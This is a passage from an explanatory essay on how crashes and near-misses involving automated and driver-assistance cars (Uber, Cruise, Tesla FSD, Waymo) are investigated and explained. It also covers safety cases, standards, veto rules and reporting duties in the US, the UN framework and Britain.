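Of the five questions about a swerve, the NTSB fully answered what happened and almost fully answered what the system computed. It also identified the design features that affected the outcome. It explained that the system was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but not why the classifier labeled the sensor data "other" at one moment and "vehicle" a second later. That would have required examining how the classifier worked and, if it was a learned one, how it was trained.

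In assessing whether the car's behaviour was acceptable, the NTSB focused mostly on people. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame, and an engineer explaining why the car drove on would name a different cause.

The labels were unusually good evidence because the next module used them to make its predictions. Labeling Herzberg "other" directly caused the prediction that she would stay still.

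### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise (2024) later published a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise had dealt with regulators.

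Exponent found that the first impact was probably unavoidable. The woman landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 s before the car hit her, the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The software detected something in the space ahead and began to brake and steer slightly right only 0.25 s before contact, so the car slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

A human driver would probably have hit the woman too. The Cruise car reached her 2.9 s after the Nissan did. Exponent assumed that people take 2 to 3 s to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and at least another 1.1 s to stop, so even the quickest driver would have needed 3.1 s. Exponent did list one shortcoming in how the software handled the moments before the impact. It had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that the collision might throw her into the Cruise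 car's lane.

The drive with the woman underneath is much harder to defend. Exponent traced it through the following steps:

1. The car's sensors detected an impact. To work out which side of the car it was on, the collision software used the last tracked position of the object.
2. The woman was lying on the road, mostly hidden from the lidar sensors that supplied this position. They could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the tracked position was wrong.
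3. The software therefore recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a less urgent response, in which the car pulls over in the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled. The software did not accept the position as a place to stop, and the car moved off again.
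5. The car reached 7.7 mph. It stopped only because its left rear wheel had been turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side of the car the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

This explanation is better than the Tempe report at identifying which feature made the difference. If Exponent is right, the car would have made an emergency stop if it had identified the side of the impact correctly, and it could have stayed where it was if its map had been correct. Either correction would probably have prevented the dragging.

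The analysis also rules out changes in how the software classified the woman as the reason the car dragged her, although such changes were central to the Tempe crash. In the last second before impact, the software classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. But its rules for responding to a collision treated everything other than a vehicle the same way, so a steady, correct label would not have changed what the car did next.

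Exponent also compared the car with a human driver. It concluded that an alert driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Exponent inspected the car, interviewed Cruise's engineers, and went through the recorded data frame by frame in Cruise's viewing software. Cruise had hired the firm and supplied the data, and Exponent stated that it could not guarantee the material was complete. It also lacked the time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. In the published version of the report, Cruise blacked out most of the rules for classifying a collision, long stretches of the analysis, and some headings. Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict how other road users would move, but readers of the public version cannot find out why the model made those predictions.

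Even so, publishing the reports let other people examine the crash. Koopman (2024), an academic at Carnegie Mellon University, based his study mainly on the 86-page technical report and the 109-page legal report. He reached his own judgements, but the evidence he used was not independent of Cruise.

The car's records let Cruise learn quickly about the dragging. The crash happened at 9.29 pm, and by 3.45 am an engineer had told colleagues that the car had moved after the impact. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise met officials later that day. In those meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but in most of them nobody mentioned the dragging. Poor internet connections probably prevented officials at three meetings from seeing the video properly. Journalists saw a shorter video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

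California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad judgement but no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. The firm interviewed Cruise's staff but not the regulators, which limits that conclusion. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the firm's clients included General Motors and its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

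The lawyers criticised the idea that Cruise could let the video "speak for itself". A video shows a car moving forward, but officials would need to be told that the software had recorded a side impact. In the fallen-load case, a maker could similarly give the motorcyclist an accurate clip that shows the load but ends before the car crosses the line, which is the part that concerns him.

### Toney, Alabama, 2025

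In early 2025 a Tesla Model 3 suddenly left a country road in Toney, Alabama, hit a tree and landed upside down. The driver, whom the news site Electrek calls Wally, said he was using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). He told the site that the wheel began to turn rapidly after an oncoming vehicle passed, and that he had no time to react. He needed seven stitches in his chin.

FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, not an ADS, so Wally was the driver and had to be ready to take over at any moment. The case is still relevant because Tesla describes recent versions of FSD as end-to-end neural networks, so if FSD turned the wheel, a learned model probably chose the path.

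Wally asked Tesla for the car's data, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving veers off road, flips car in scary crash*. Electrek suggested that the network had responded to tree shadows on the road, but called this speculation. Futurism also reported that the cause was unclear. In describing the video, it mentioned the shadows and a truck that passed in the other direction just before the swerve.

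The best public discussion of the data is *Self driving cars are still decades away*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board in which anonymous contributors examined a chart of Tesla data that a driver had posted after a crash. The details fit the crash in Toney, although nobody in the thread names the place. According to the contributors, the chart shows speed, braking, steering angle and steering torque, the twisting force on the steering shaft. They put the first impact at about 40 mph, about 1.5 s after the car began to veer. Exponent's report says attentive drivers need 1.1 to 1.6 s to react even to a hazard they expect, so Wally's claim that he had no time is plausible.

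The chart's steering angle can't show whether the driver or the power-steering motor turned the wheel, because a Model 3's steering wheel is mechanically connected to the front wheels and turns with them in either case. Torque is more useful for telling them apart. Some contributors thought the driver might have turned the wheel, perhaps by resting an arm on it, which would have overridden FSD. Others doubted that a sensor on the shaft could distinguish a hand at one end from a motor at the other.

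The torque reading can partly settle this dispute. If the motor turns the shaft and nobody is holding the steering wheel, the sensor should detect only the small torque needed to get the wheel moving. For a typical steering wheel making a quarter turn in half a second, that is about 1 newton metre, equivalent to a pull of about 5 N (the weight of half a kilogram) at the rim. The wheel would also lag behind the motor, so the shaft would at first twist in the opposite direction from how it twists when a driver begins the turn. A large torque in the direction of the turn, starting before the wheel moved, would therefore be strong evidence that the driver had turned it.

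An investigator would need many readings a second to see which came first. One contributor suggested that the chart might have only one a second, so its smooth lines would connect just one or two readings from the entire swerve. Filtering could also have altered the timing. The chart, as the thread describes it, is therefore not enough to determine who was steering.

The participants also argued from other cases. One said that several drivers had reported similar swerves with the same version of FSD, and another replied that drivers often falsely blame the software. Both points affect how likely each account is, but neither is evidence about this turn.

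A record of the requested steering angle would have been far more useful, because if the request changed before the wheel did, FSD started the turn. The new UN rules would require this record only for an ADS.

Even this record wouldn't show why FSD commanded the turn. Replaying the scene without the shadows or without the truck could test whether either caused it. But only Tesla is likely to have had both the model and the full sensor data, and it does not appear to have published such a test.

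### Later crashes in which FSD may have been steering

In Houston on 18 August 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck reached a fork on a raised motorway where its route curved right, but went straight and hit a concrete barrier. The driver's lawyers released dashcam video and said FSD had been in use. According to Electrek, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the company's logs showed the driver had disengaged the system four seconds before impact.

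Both statements can be true. At 60 mph a car covers 107 m in four seconds, so FSD might already have set the car on the wrong course when the driver took over, or the driver might have disengaged it while there was still plenty of room. FSD's planned path in the seconds before the handover would help show which happened. Musk's reply gives the time of the handover, but not that path or the reasons for it.

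The US safety board is investigating a more recent crash. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 went straight on at a junction in Katy, Texas, where the road ended and traffic had to turn right. It hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that FSD was on, according to Fortune (2026).

Tesla gave an account within days, which Electrek (2026) described as the company's interpretation of its own logs. Electrek also reported that NHTSA would retrieve the car's data independently. In July, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirmed that the driver had engaged FSD. But data recovered from the car showed that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

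These findings explain the car's speed better than its steering. The NTSB hasn't said whether FSD was still controlling the wheel, but that may not matter much, because neither the driver nor the software could have made the turn at 70 mph. At that speed, even tyres that can provide 10 m/s² of sideways acceleration can't follow a curve tighter than about 98 m in radius. A street corner with a radius of 10 m would limit the car to about 22 mph. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

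Other cases may involve a steering choice by FSD, but the public can learn very little about them. Makers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. According to Electrek, Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85 per cent of the industry's total. One covers a fatal crash in December 2025, when a Model Y left Alabama Highway 157. Electrek found that Tesla marked the system "Verified Engaged" and gave the speed as 55 mph, but redacted the description of events and the software version, so the public doesn't know whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older system. A car at 55 mph travels about 740 m in 30 seconds, so a report of this kind doesn't by itself prove that the software was steering when the car left the road.

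In another case, a Model Y turned left at 24 mph across the path of a pickup that had right of way, causing a fatal collision in Batavia, Illinois, in March 2026. Basenor's *Fatal Model Y FSD Crash Confirmed by Tesla Data*, a post by a Tesla accessories seller based on press reports, states that Tesla again marked the system as engaged and redacted the version, and that it holds the recorder data, telematics and video. If that is correct, a replay could show whether the pickup affected the car's plan at all. The post is too weak a source to establish much more than that the case deserves an official investigation.

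NHTSA's broader investigations have identified patterns across crashes. One investigation, into FSD in poor visibility, identified nine incidents. Tesla's analysis suggested that an update to the software that detects impaired camera views might have affected three of them. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This suggests that Tesla's records contain some readable information about what the system detected, even though a learned model does the driving.

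That gives engineers a problem to work on, but it explains failures to detect and warn, not why a car steered at a particular angle. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. According to Electrek, NHTSA is conducting an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million Teslas, which is the last step before it can force a recall.

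### Whether anyone has traced a learned turn to its cause

As of October 2026, no public crash investigation appears to have traced an end-to-end model's steering choice to its cause. Researchers did find causes, or rule them out, in the replays described earlier, but they used recorded scenes and models they could run themselves. Kenny and colleagues' traffic-cone test involved a real car, but it concerned braking and there was no crash.

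Such a turn may still be explainable, because nobody has published a counterfactual replay for any of the Tesla cases. Tesla may have run one privately. Outsiders don't have the model, and investigators of driver assistance often have good reason to focus on the human. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot, for example, its main findings concerned weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Investigators would have fewer reasons to limit their focus to the human if an ADS were driving with nobody at the wheel.

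The architecture does affect how engineers can correct a fault, though. Suppose an end-to-end model had been driving the Uber car in Tempe. Its log might have contained images and a series of almost straight paths, with no labels. Investigators could have replayed the scene with a crosswalk painted under Herzberg's feet, or with the bicycle removed. If the car had braked only when the crosswalk was there, they would have found much the same weakness the NTSB described. But they would not have found a specific step that Uber's engineers could correct directly, such as the one that discarded her tracking history. The engineers would probably have had to retrain the model and test whether it had improved.

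Readable steps also help only the people who have access to them. Uber let the NTSB see the playback, and the NTSB published a detailed timeline. Cruise's engineers could follow every step of the pullover, but many of the steps were blacked out in the public version. If an independent laboratory fully replayed an end-to-end model, the public could get a better explanation of it than of a modular system whose maker releases nothing.

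The table compares the main cases. In all of them, it is still unclear why training gave the system its tendencies, to the extent that training played a part.

| Case | What the records covered | Who had access | What investigators could answer | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 (modular ADS, test operator) | Detections, labels, predicted paths, plans, motion and video | Uber and the NTSB; the public through the NTSB's report | What happened, what the system computed, and which design features mattered | Why the labels kept changing |
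| San Francisco, 2023 (modular ADS) | Tracked objects, predictions, collision response, motion and video | Cruise and Exponent; the public in redacted form | What happened, why the car moved off again, and how an alert driver would have behaved | Why the learned prediction model produced its predictions; the redacted rules |
| Toney, 2025 (driver assistance) | Speed, braking, steering angle and torque, if the posted chart is from this crash | Tesla; the driver in part | That the car veered and hit a tree about 1.5 s later | Who turned the wheel and, if FSD did, why |
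| Houston, 2025 (driver assistance) | Dashcam video; time of disengagement, according to Musk | Tesla; the driver's lawyers have the video | That the car went straight on at a curve | What path FSD had planned before the driver took over |
| Katy, 2026 (driver assistance) | Accelerator, speed, system status and security video | The NTSB and Tesla; NHTSA has its own investigation | That the driver overrode FSD and was going too fast to turn | Whether FSD was still steering; the probable cause |

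## Safety assurance for situations nobody listed in advance

Developers can't write a rule for every object that might fall off a truck, so before a car goes on the road, they have to argue that it will cope with situations nobody thought of. They usually make this argument in a safety case, which consists of a claim about safety, evidence, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

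A safety case records what the developer believed about the car's steering, so after a near-miss an investigator can look for the belief that was wrong. It doesn't explain why the car steered as it did in a particular situation.

### A small safety case for evasive steering

Suppose a developer claims that its car can swerve around an obstacle on a motorway without putting anyone nearby at unreasonable risk. Engineers can't test a claim that broad, so they divide it into narrower ones. The entries below are invented.

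| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects obstacles early enough to brake or swerve | Track tests with 40 objects, by day and night | The load looks like none of the 40 |
| The car swerves only when braking would not be enough | 3,000 simulated obstacles | Real tyres grip less well than simulated ones |
| The planned path leaves motorcyclists at least 0.5 m | 600 simulated swerves with a motorcyclist alongside | All the simulated riders keep to the middle of their lane |
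| The car follows the planned path to within 10 cm | Track tests at 25 m/s | The road is wet or the tyres are worn |
| Situations outside the tests are very rare, or the car copes with them | Millions of kilometres of driving, and monitoring of the fleet | The driving included no swerve beside a rider |

If the first four claims are true, a swerve should be safe in the situations the engineers tested, and the fifth claim extends that conclusion to untested ones.

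The third claim can look much better supported than it is. Suppose the car left enough room in all 600 simulated swerves. If it failed in 0.5 per cent of such cases, it would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.995⁶⁰⁰) of succeeding in all 600. The engineers could therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.5 per cent, but only for riders like the simulated ones.

A rider 0.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane is 2.15 m from the side of the car. A 1.5 m swerve toward him still leaves a gap of 0.65 m, so a network that ignores motorcyclists would pass all 600 tests. But the motorcyclist in the example was 1.6 m away.

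Still, engineers can repair that claim by varying the riders' positions. The fifth claim is the weakest because nobody can fairly sample situations that nobody has thought of. Extensive driving experience helps less than it might seem to. When NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025, it noted that the company's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. If a dangerous situation arises once every 100 million miles on average, a company that has driven 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of never having met it. At two million miles a week, it would then meet the situation about once a year.

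### What the standards add

Several published standards help developers build such an argument and help others criticise it. ISO 26262, the long-established standard for car electronics, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor. A network that shifts the car 1.5 m regardless of where the rider is has not malfunctioned in this sense, because it is doing what training made it do.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of danger, in which a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer in the example knew about the scenario of a load in an otherwise empty road, but not the hazardous one of a load with a rider 1.6 m away. Developers are supposed to make known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones through varied simulation, long road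 tests and data from cars in use.

The search can't list what it has missed, but statistics can roughly estimate how much is missing. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is about the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of events. If a developer has recorded 2,000 evasive manoeuvres and 60 types occurred only once, about 3 per cent of future manoeuvres should be of types it has never seen. The answer depends on how finely engineers divide the types. For example, the same record might include 50 cases of "load on motorway" but none of "load on motorway with a rider within 2 m".

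ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers how developers set safety requirements for AI components, choose and check their training data, test them, and monitor them after release. For evasive steering, a data requirement might call for examples with riders at every distance from the lane line. A record of that requirement would help explain why training gave the network its tendency, which no public crash investigation has settled.

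UL 4600, first published in 2020, focuses on the safety case. Koopman, who later studied the Cruise crash, was its main author. It lists many topics and common mistakes for the developer to address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. For the third claim in the table, an indicator could count how often a car passes a rider with less than 0.5 m to spare. A single pass at 10 cm would warrant an investigation even if nobody was hurt.

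ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives developers guidance on designing, verifying and validating the whole vehicle for automation at Levels 3 and 4. Verification checks that the car meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is good enough for the road. If the specification required only that the car avoid touching the motorcyclist, the swerve would pass verification, and only validation could reveal that a 10 cm gap was too small.

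These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. A developer could follow all five and still be unable to explain a particular swerve, because the documents mainly concern whether the overall risk is acceptable.

### Duties under the UN rules

UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26, which also introduce the new recorder, make a safety case a legal requirement in countries that apply them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the GTR also requires a safety management system, monitoring of cars in use, and testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

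A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for controlling risk, from development until the cars leave service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, says the system must undergo periodic independent audits, both internal and external. In the fallen-load case, an auditor could ask who decided that riders in the middle of the lane were enough.

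Makers must also show that their simulations are credible. An engineer might perform the same swerve on a track and in the simulator. If the real car moved 1.50 m and the simulated one 1.45 m, the 5 cm error would be small for most purposes, but it is half the gap that separated the car from the motorcyclist. Showing that the simulator models tyres accurately also doesn't show that its simulated riders behave like real ones.

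Once the cars are in use, the maker must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report those to the authorities, and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards. The motorcyclist's near-miss would help other riders only if it counts as safety-relevant, and a threshold based on injury or damage would exclude it.

The draft's requirements for driving are general. One reads "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity", which would have been hard to reconcile with Uber's decision in Tempe not to brake hard when braking would only soften an impact. But Sidley notes that the GTR sets no numerical performance limits. US federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and the firm thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the GTR into its regulations.

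Flexible rules depend on the people who assess the evidence, who may lack the means to judge a neural network. Britain and Germany warned in a proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how makers develop AI. The UN forum set up a working group on AI in response. A year later Sweden's representative said that authorities still needed clarity, in the longer term, on how to assess the use of AI.

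GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) should help, as its listed subjects include simulation credibility, safety cases and performance in critical situations. UN delegates could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

However, its drafters couldn't agree on how to analyse criticality, which broadly means how close a situation comes to a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes an August proposal to delete the passage on it. The testing subgroup had considered several options without reaching consensus, and concluded that the possible compromises added little to guidelines from 2024.

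The disagreement is understandable, because reasonable measures can rank the same events differently. When the car detected the load, it was 1.5 s from a collision. By the time it could respond, stopping would have required braking at 25² / (2 × 30.5) = 10.2 m/s², slightly more than ordinary tyres can provide. Both measures describe the danger from the load, so they would have had the same values if the car had stayed in its lane and hit it, while the distance to the motorcyclist would have stayed at a comfortable 1.6 m. A developer that looks for critical events using only the road ahead could therefore miss the danger its own car creates to the side.

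### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

One technical safeguard is novelty detection, in which software checks whether a scene is unlike the training data. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the numbers that one layer produces. They calculate the average and the usual spread, and on the road the software compares each new image with them. For a single number, the score is

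novelty score = distance from the training average / standard deviation in training

Full versions of the score combine hundreds of numbers and account for which ones usually rise and fall together. If the score passes a threshold, the car can slow down, leave more room, or save its data for engineers.

The threshold is hard to set because a car processes so many images. At ten images a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary images raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. To average one false alarm every ten hours, it can flag no more than one ordinary image in 360,000.

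Suppose the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar images each follow a bell curve, with the unfamiliar ones three standard deviations higher on average. The first threshold would then catch 75 per cent of unfamiliar images, and the second only 6 per cent. Combining several images improves detection, but waiting for five takes half a second, in which the car travels 12.5 m.

An unfamiliar situation also isn't necessarily dangerous. PilotNet apparently handled a type of construction vehicle that was absent from its training data. In the tests of image encoders described earlier, the general-purpose ones reacted more to darkness and rain than to a vehicle or pedestrian, so a detector based on them might flag a wet road and miss the load. A detector that uses the network's own numbers will miss motorcyclists if the network barely represents them. It may also miss a new combination of a load and a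 rider if each is familiar on its own.

Even a correct alarm may come too late. When the car detected the load, it was already too close to stop. Novelty detection is more useful when the scene becomes unusual earlier, for example when a badly secured load begins to shift on the truck. It can also help after the event, because a high novelty score is a reason to save the recording.

### A rule that can veto the network

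Engineers can also let a learned network propose a path and have conventional software check it against written rules. The checker predicts where the car and other road users will be and measures the gaps between them. If the path breaks a rule, the checker rejects it and the car uses another path or a backup manoeuvre, such as braking in its lane. The car in Kenny and colleagues' road test had built-in rules of this general kind.

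This doesn't require a separate rule for every situation. A rule such as "leave motorcyclists at least 0.5 m" specifies a distance, so it applies whether the car is avoiding a load, a deer or a pothole. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could supply such rules.

In the fallen-load case, the checker would reject the network's path because it leaves a gap of only 0.1 m. Getting another path from the network probably wouldn't help, because its fifty sampled paths needed 17 to 23 degrees of steering, and even 17 degrees corresponds to a shift of about 1.3 m and a gap of 0.3 m. The checker would need its own simple planner that could reduce the shift to 1.1 m, or brake if that wasn't enough to clear the load.

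The check must also be quick. The original swerve left 3 m to spare, which the car covers in 0.12 s.

The veto is only as reliable as the information the checker uses. If the car's perception system overestimates the distance to the rider by 40 cm, the checker will calculate a gap of 0.5 m and approve a path that leaves 0.1 m. An end-to-end model may not produce a list of objects, in which case the checker needs its own perception software, which can also make mistakes. Rules can also conflict, so somebody has to decide in advance which one takes priority.

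### What a logged veto explains

If the software records each check, part of the steering becomes easy to explain. For the fallen load, the log might contain these entries:

| Path | Steering angle | Predicted gap to motorcyclist | Gap required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's proposal, 1.5 m left | 20° | 0.1 m | 0.5 m | Rejected |
| Reduced path, 1.1 m left | 15° | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | Accepted |

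An engineer can now say that the wheel turned 15 degrees instead of 20 because the network's 20-degree path would have passed too close to the rider. This explanation is faithful as long as the log contains the same numbers that the checker used. Anyone with the software can confirm it by removing the rider and seeing that the checker then accepts the 20-degree path.

The log doesn't explain why the network proposed 1.5 m, but engineers can use patterns of vetoes to decide what to investigate. If the checker rejects most of the network's swerves near motorcyclists, the network probably gives riders too little weight. In Kenny and colleagues' test, such a log could have exposed the planner's weakness with cyclists while the car was still stopping correctly.

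An approval can also help investigators explain what went wrong. Suppose the car passes a rider at 0.1 m, but the approved gap in the log was 0.5 m. Either the car misjudged where the rider was or would go, or it failed to follow the approved path. Investigators can check both possibilities against the images and the recorded motion.

### Japan's work on end-to-end driving

Regulators are still deciding how much explanation to require from systems without readable steps. In late 2026 Japan gave UN vehicle experts a status update on end-to-end driving, based on comments from governments and industry. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the comments covered five topics:

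- explainability and root-cause analysis
- safety assurance, including unknown scenarios
- training data and retraining
- whether existing rules apply and what else might be needed
- other matters, such as technology neutrality and coordination with the UN working group on AI

The shared view was that explainability matters but that end-to-end systems need no special treatment under No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs' summary doesn't attribute this view to particular governments or companies, so it doesn't show who would support a binding requirement.

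Japan proposes to study explainability as a basis for root-cause analysis and corrective action. It also wants to begin discussing how regulators should respond, which is the second of three planned steps. Possible outcomes include amending No. 185 or revising the guidance.

Linking explainability to corrective action is sensible because it gives regulators a practical way to judge an explanation, by whether it helps engineers stop the event from happening again. Equal treatment is harder to put into practice. A rule that requires every maker to find the root cause is neutrally worded, but it is much harder to meet for a maker that, unlike Uber after the Tempe crash, has no single step to correct.

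### When the remedy is retraining

Retraining can stop a fault without revealing its cause. It may change millions of weights at once, so engineers can't tell from a safe swerve in the next replay which change mattered. They can learn more by training several models that differ in one respect. Suppose they test each on 100 rider positions, spread evenly between 1 m and 3 m from the car, and get these invented results.

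| Model | Positions in which the rider gets less than 0.5 m |
|---|---|
| Original | 50 |
| Retrained with 5,000 extra clips of ordinary driving | 48 |
| Retrained with 5,000 extra clips of swerves near riders | 4 |
| Retrained with a heavier penalty for passing close to riders | 6 |

Given the second row, retraining or more data alone probably did not fix the fault. The engineers would train each version several times from different starting weights to rule out luck.

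But the last two rows both meet the usual definition of a root cause, a condition that, once corrected, stops the event from recurring. The developer could truthfully blame the missing clips or the weak penalty. It could also blame its own procedures, because nobody had tested riders at different distances. For a learned system, "the root cause" is often just one of several conditions that could have been corrected to prevent the event. A regulator should ask for the comparison that supports the chosen change, and for evidence that the new model hasn't become worse at something else.

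If a developer has no remedy yet, it can restrict where or when its cars drive. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software might enter closed motorway construction zones and continue at speed. According to a notice from NHTSA (2026), the company changed the scope of its operations while it developed a remedy. Such a restriction can protect people before anybody understands the fault, if engineers can tell where it is likely to matter.

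### Waymo and the school buses

An earlier Waymo recall shows how correctly diagnosing one cause of a fault can leave others in place. In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it too soon.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August then changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the system sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the car moved on to get out of the way. Each feature had a sensible purpose, but together they produced behaviour that Waymo evidently had not anticipated. The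 same can happen when engineers retrain a network to improve one skill.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, although the company linked it to this fault only later. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while studying a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed on 10 December, after the fix was complete. After the update, the system no longer prioritised moving out of the way over staying still for a bus. As described, this change is closer to a rule about priorities than to retraining. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

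The violations continued. In a letter, the Austin school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the update. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the new software. But the district reported at least three violations after the update was complete, according to The Washington Times (2025), and its total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

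At least one of the later cases involved something else, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

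The recorded question and answer explain much of this decision without any analysis of a network. They don't explain why the software needed the assistant's help, or why the assistant answered incorrectly. A rule against passing an active school bus would not have helped unless the car recognised the signals itself or the assistant answered correctly. Correcting the conflict over priority vehicles would not have prevented this case either.

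In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is good evidence that the update didn't end the problem, but not that it had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, so most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even if they had become much less frequent. The total number of incidents would help to settle this, but NHTSA treated it as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing.

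Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. NHTSA is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. As of mid-November 2026, it had not published an answer to either question, and the NTSB had not announced a probable cause.

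## What can reasonably be demanded after a near-miss or a crash

NHTSA can require Waymo to answer its questions about school buses, but the motorcyclist has no such power, even though the car came within 10 cm of him. What he can obtain depends on where he lives and, in most places, on whether the car injured him.

### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, in effect since 16 June 2025, sets the main reporting duty in the United States. It applies if an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. The company must report the crash within five days of hearing about it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or any vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user", a category that includes motorcyclists. For an ADS, the five-day limit also applies if a vehicle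 needed towing. Many ADS crashes that only damaged property go into a monthly report. Late or untruthful reporting can cost a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

Under the order, a crash is a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything, if its steering contributed to another vehicle's impact. The company does not have to report this near-miss, because the motorcyclist stayed upright and there was no impact. If he had veered away from the car, hit the barrier and gone to hospital, the company would have had to report the crash within five days.

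In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged and declined to add near-misses because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. It estimated that each report takes about two hours and costs $252.58 in labour, and expected about 9,600 reports a year. The order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) does not list that regulation among the agency's latest initiatives. Fischer's *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026) reports that the US government's September strategy leaves the reporting duties fully in force.

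A crash report alerts NHTSA early and helps it decide what to investigate, but the report doesn't have to explain why the car steered as it did. The public can read the reports, but a company may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of events. An injured rider would probably most want to see that description. The motorcyclist in the near-miss can complain to NHTSA, which also considers incidents without a crash, but his complaint doesn't oblige the company to send him anything.

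### Inspectors in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes and reduce risk, but not to establish blame or liability. They could investigate a near-miss that could have harmed a person or damaged property, unless regulations exclude that kind of incident.

An inspector will be able to demand information and material, and to forbid anyone to access, move or alter specified items. With a learned system, the power to forbid changes may matter as much as the power to demand documents. An inspector could use it to stop the company deleting the recording of the swerve or the version of the model that drove the car.

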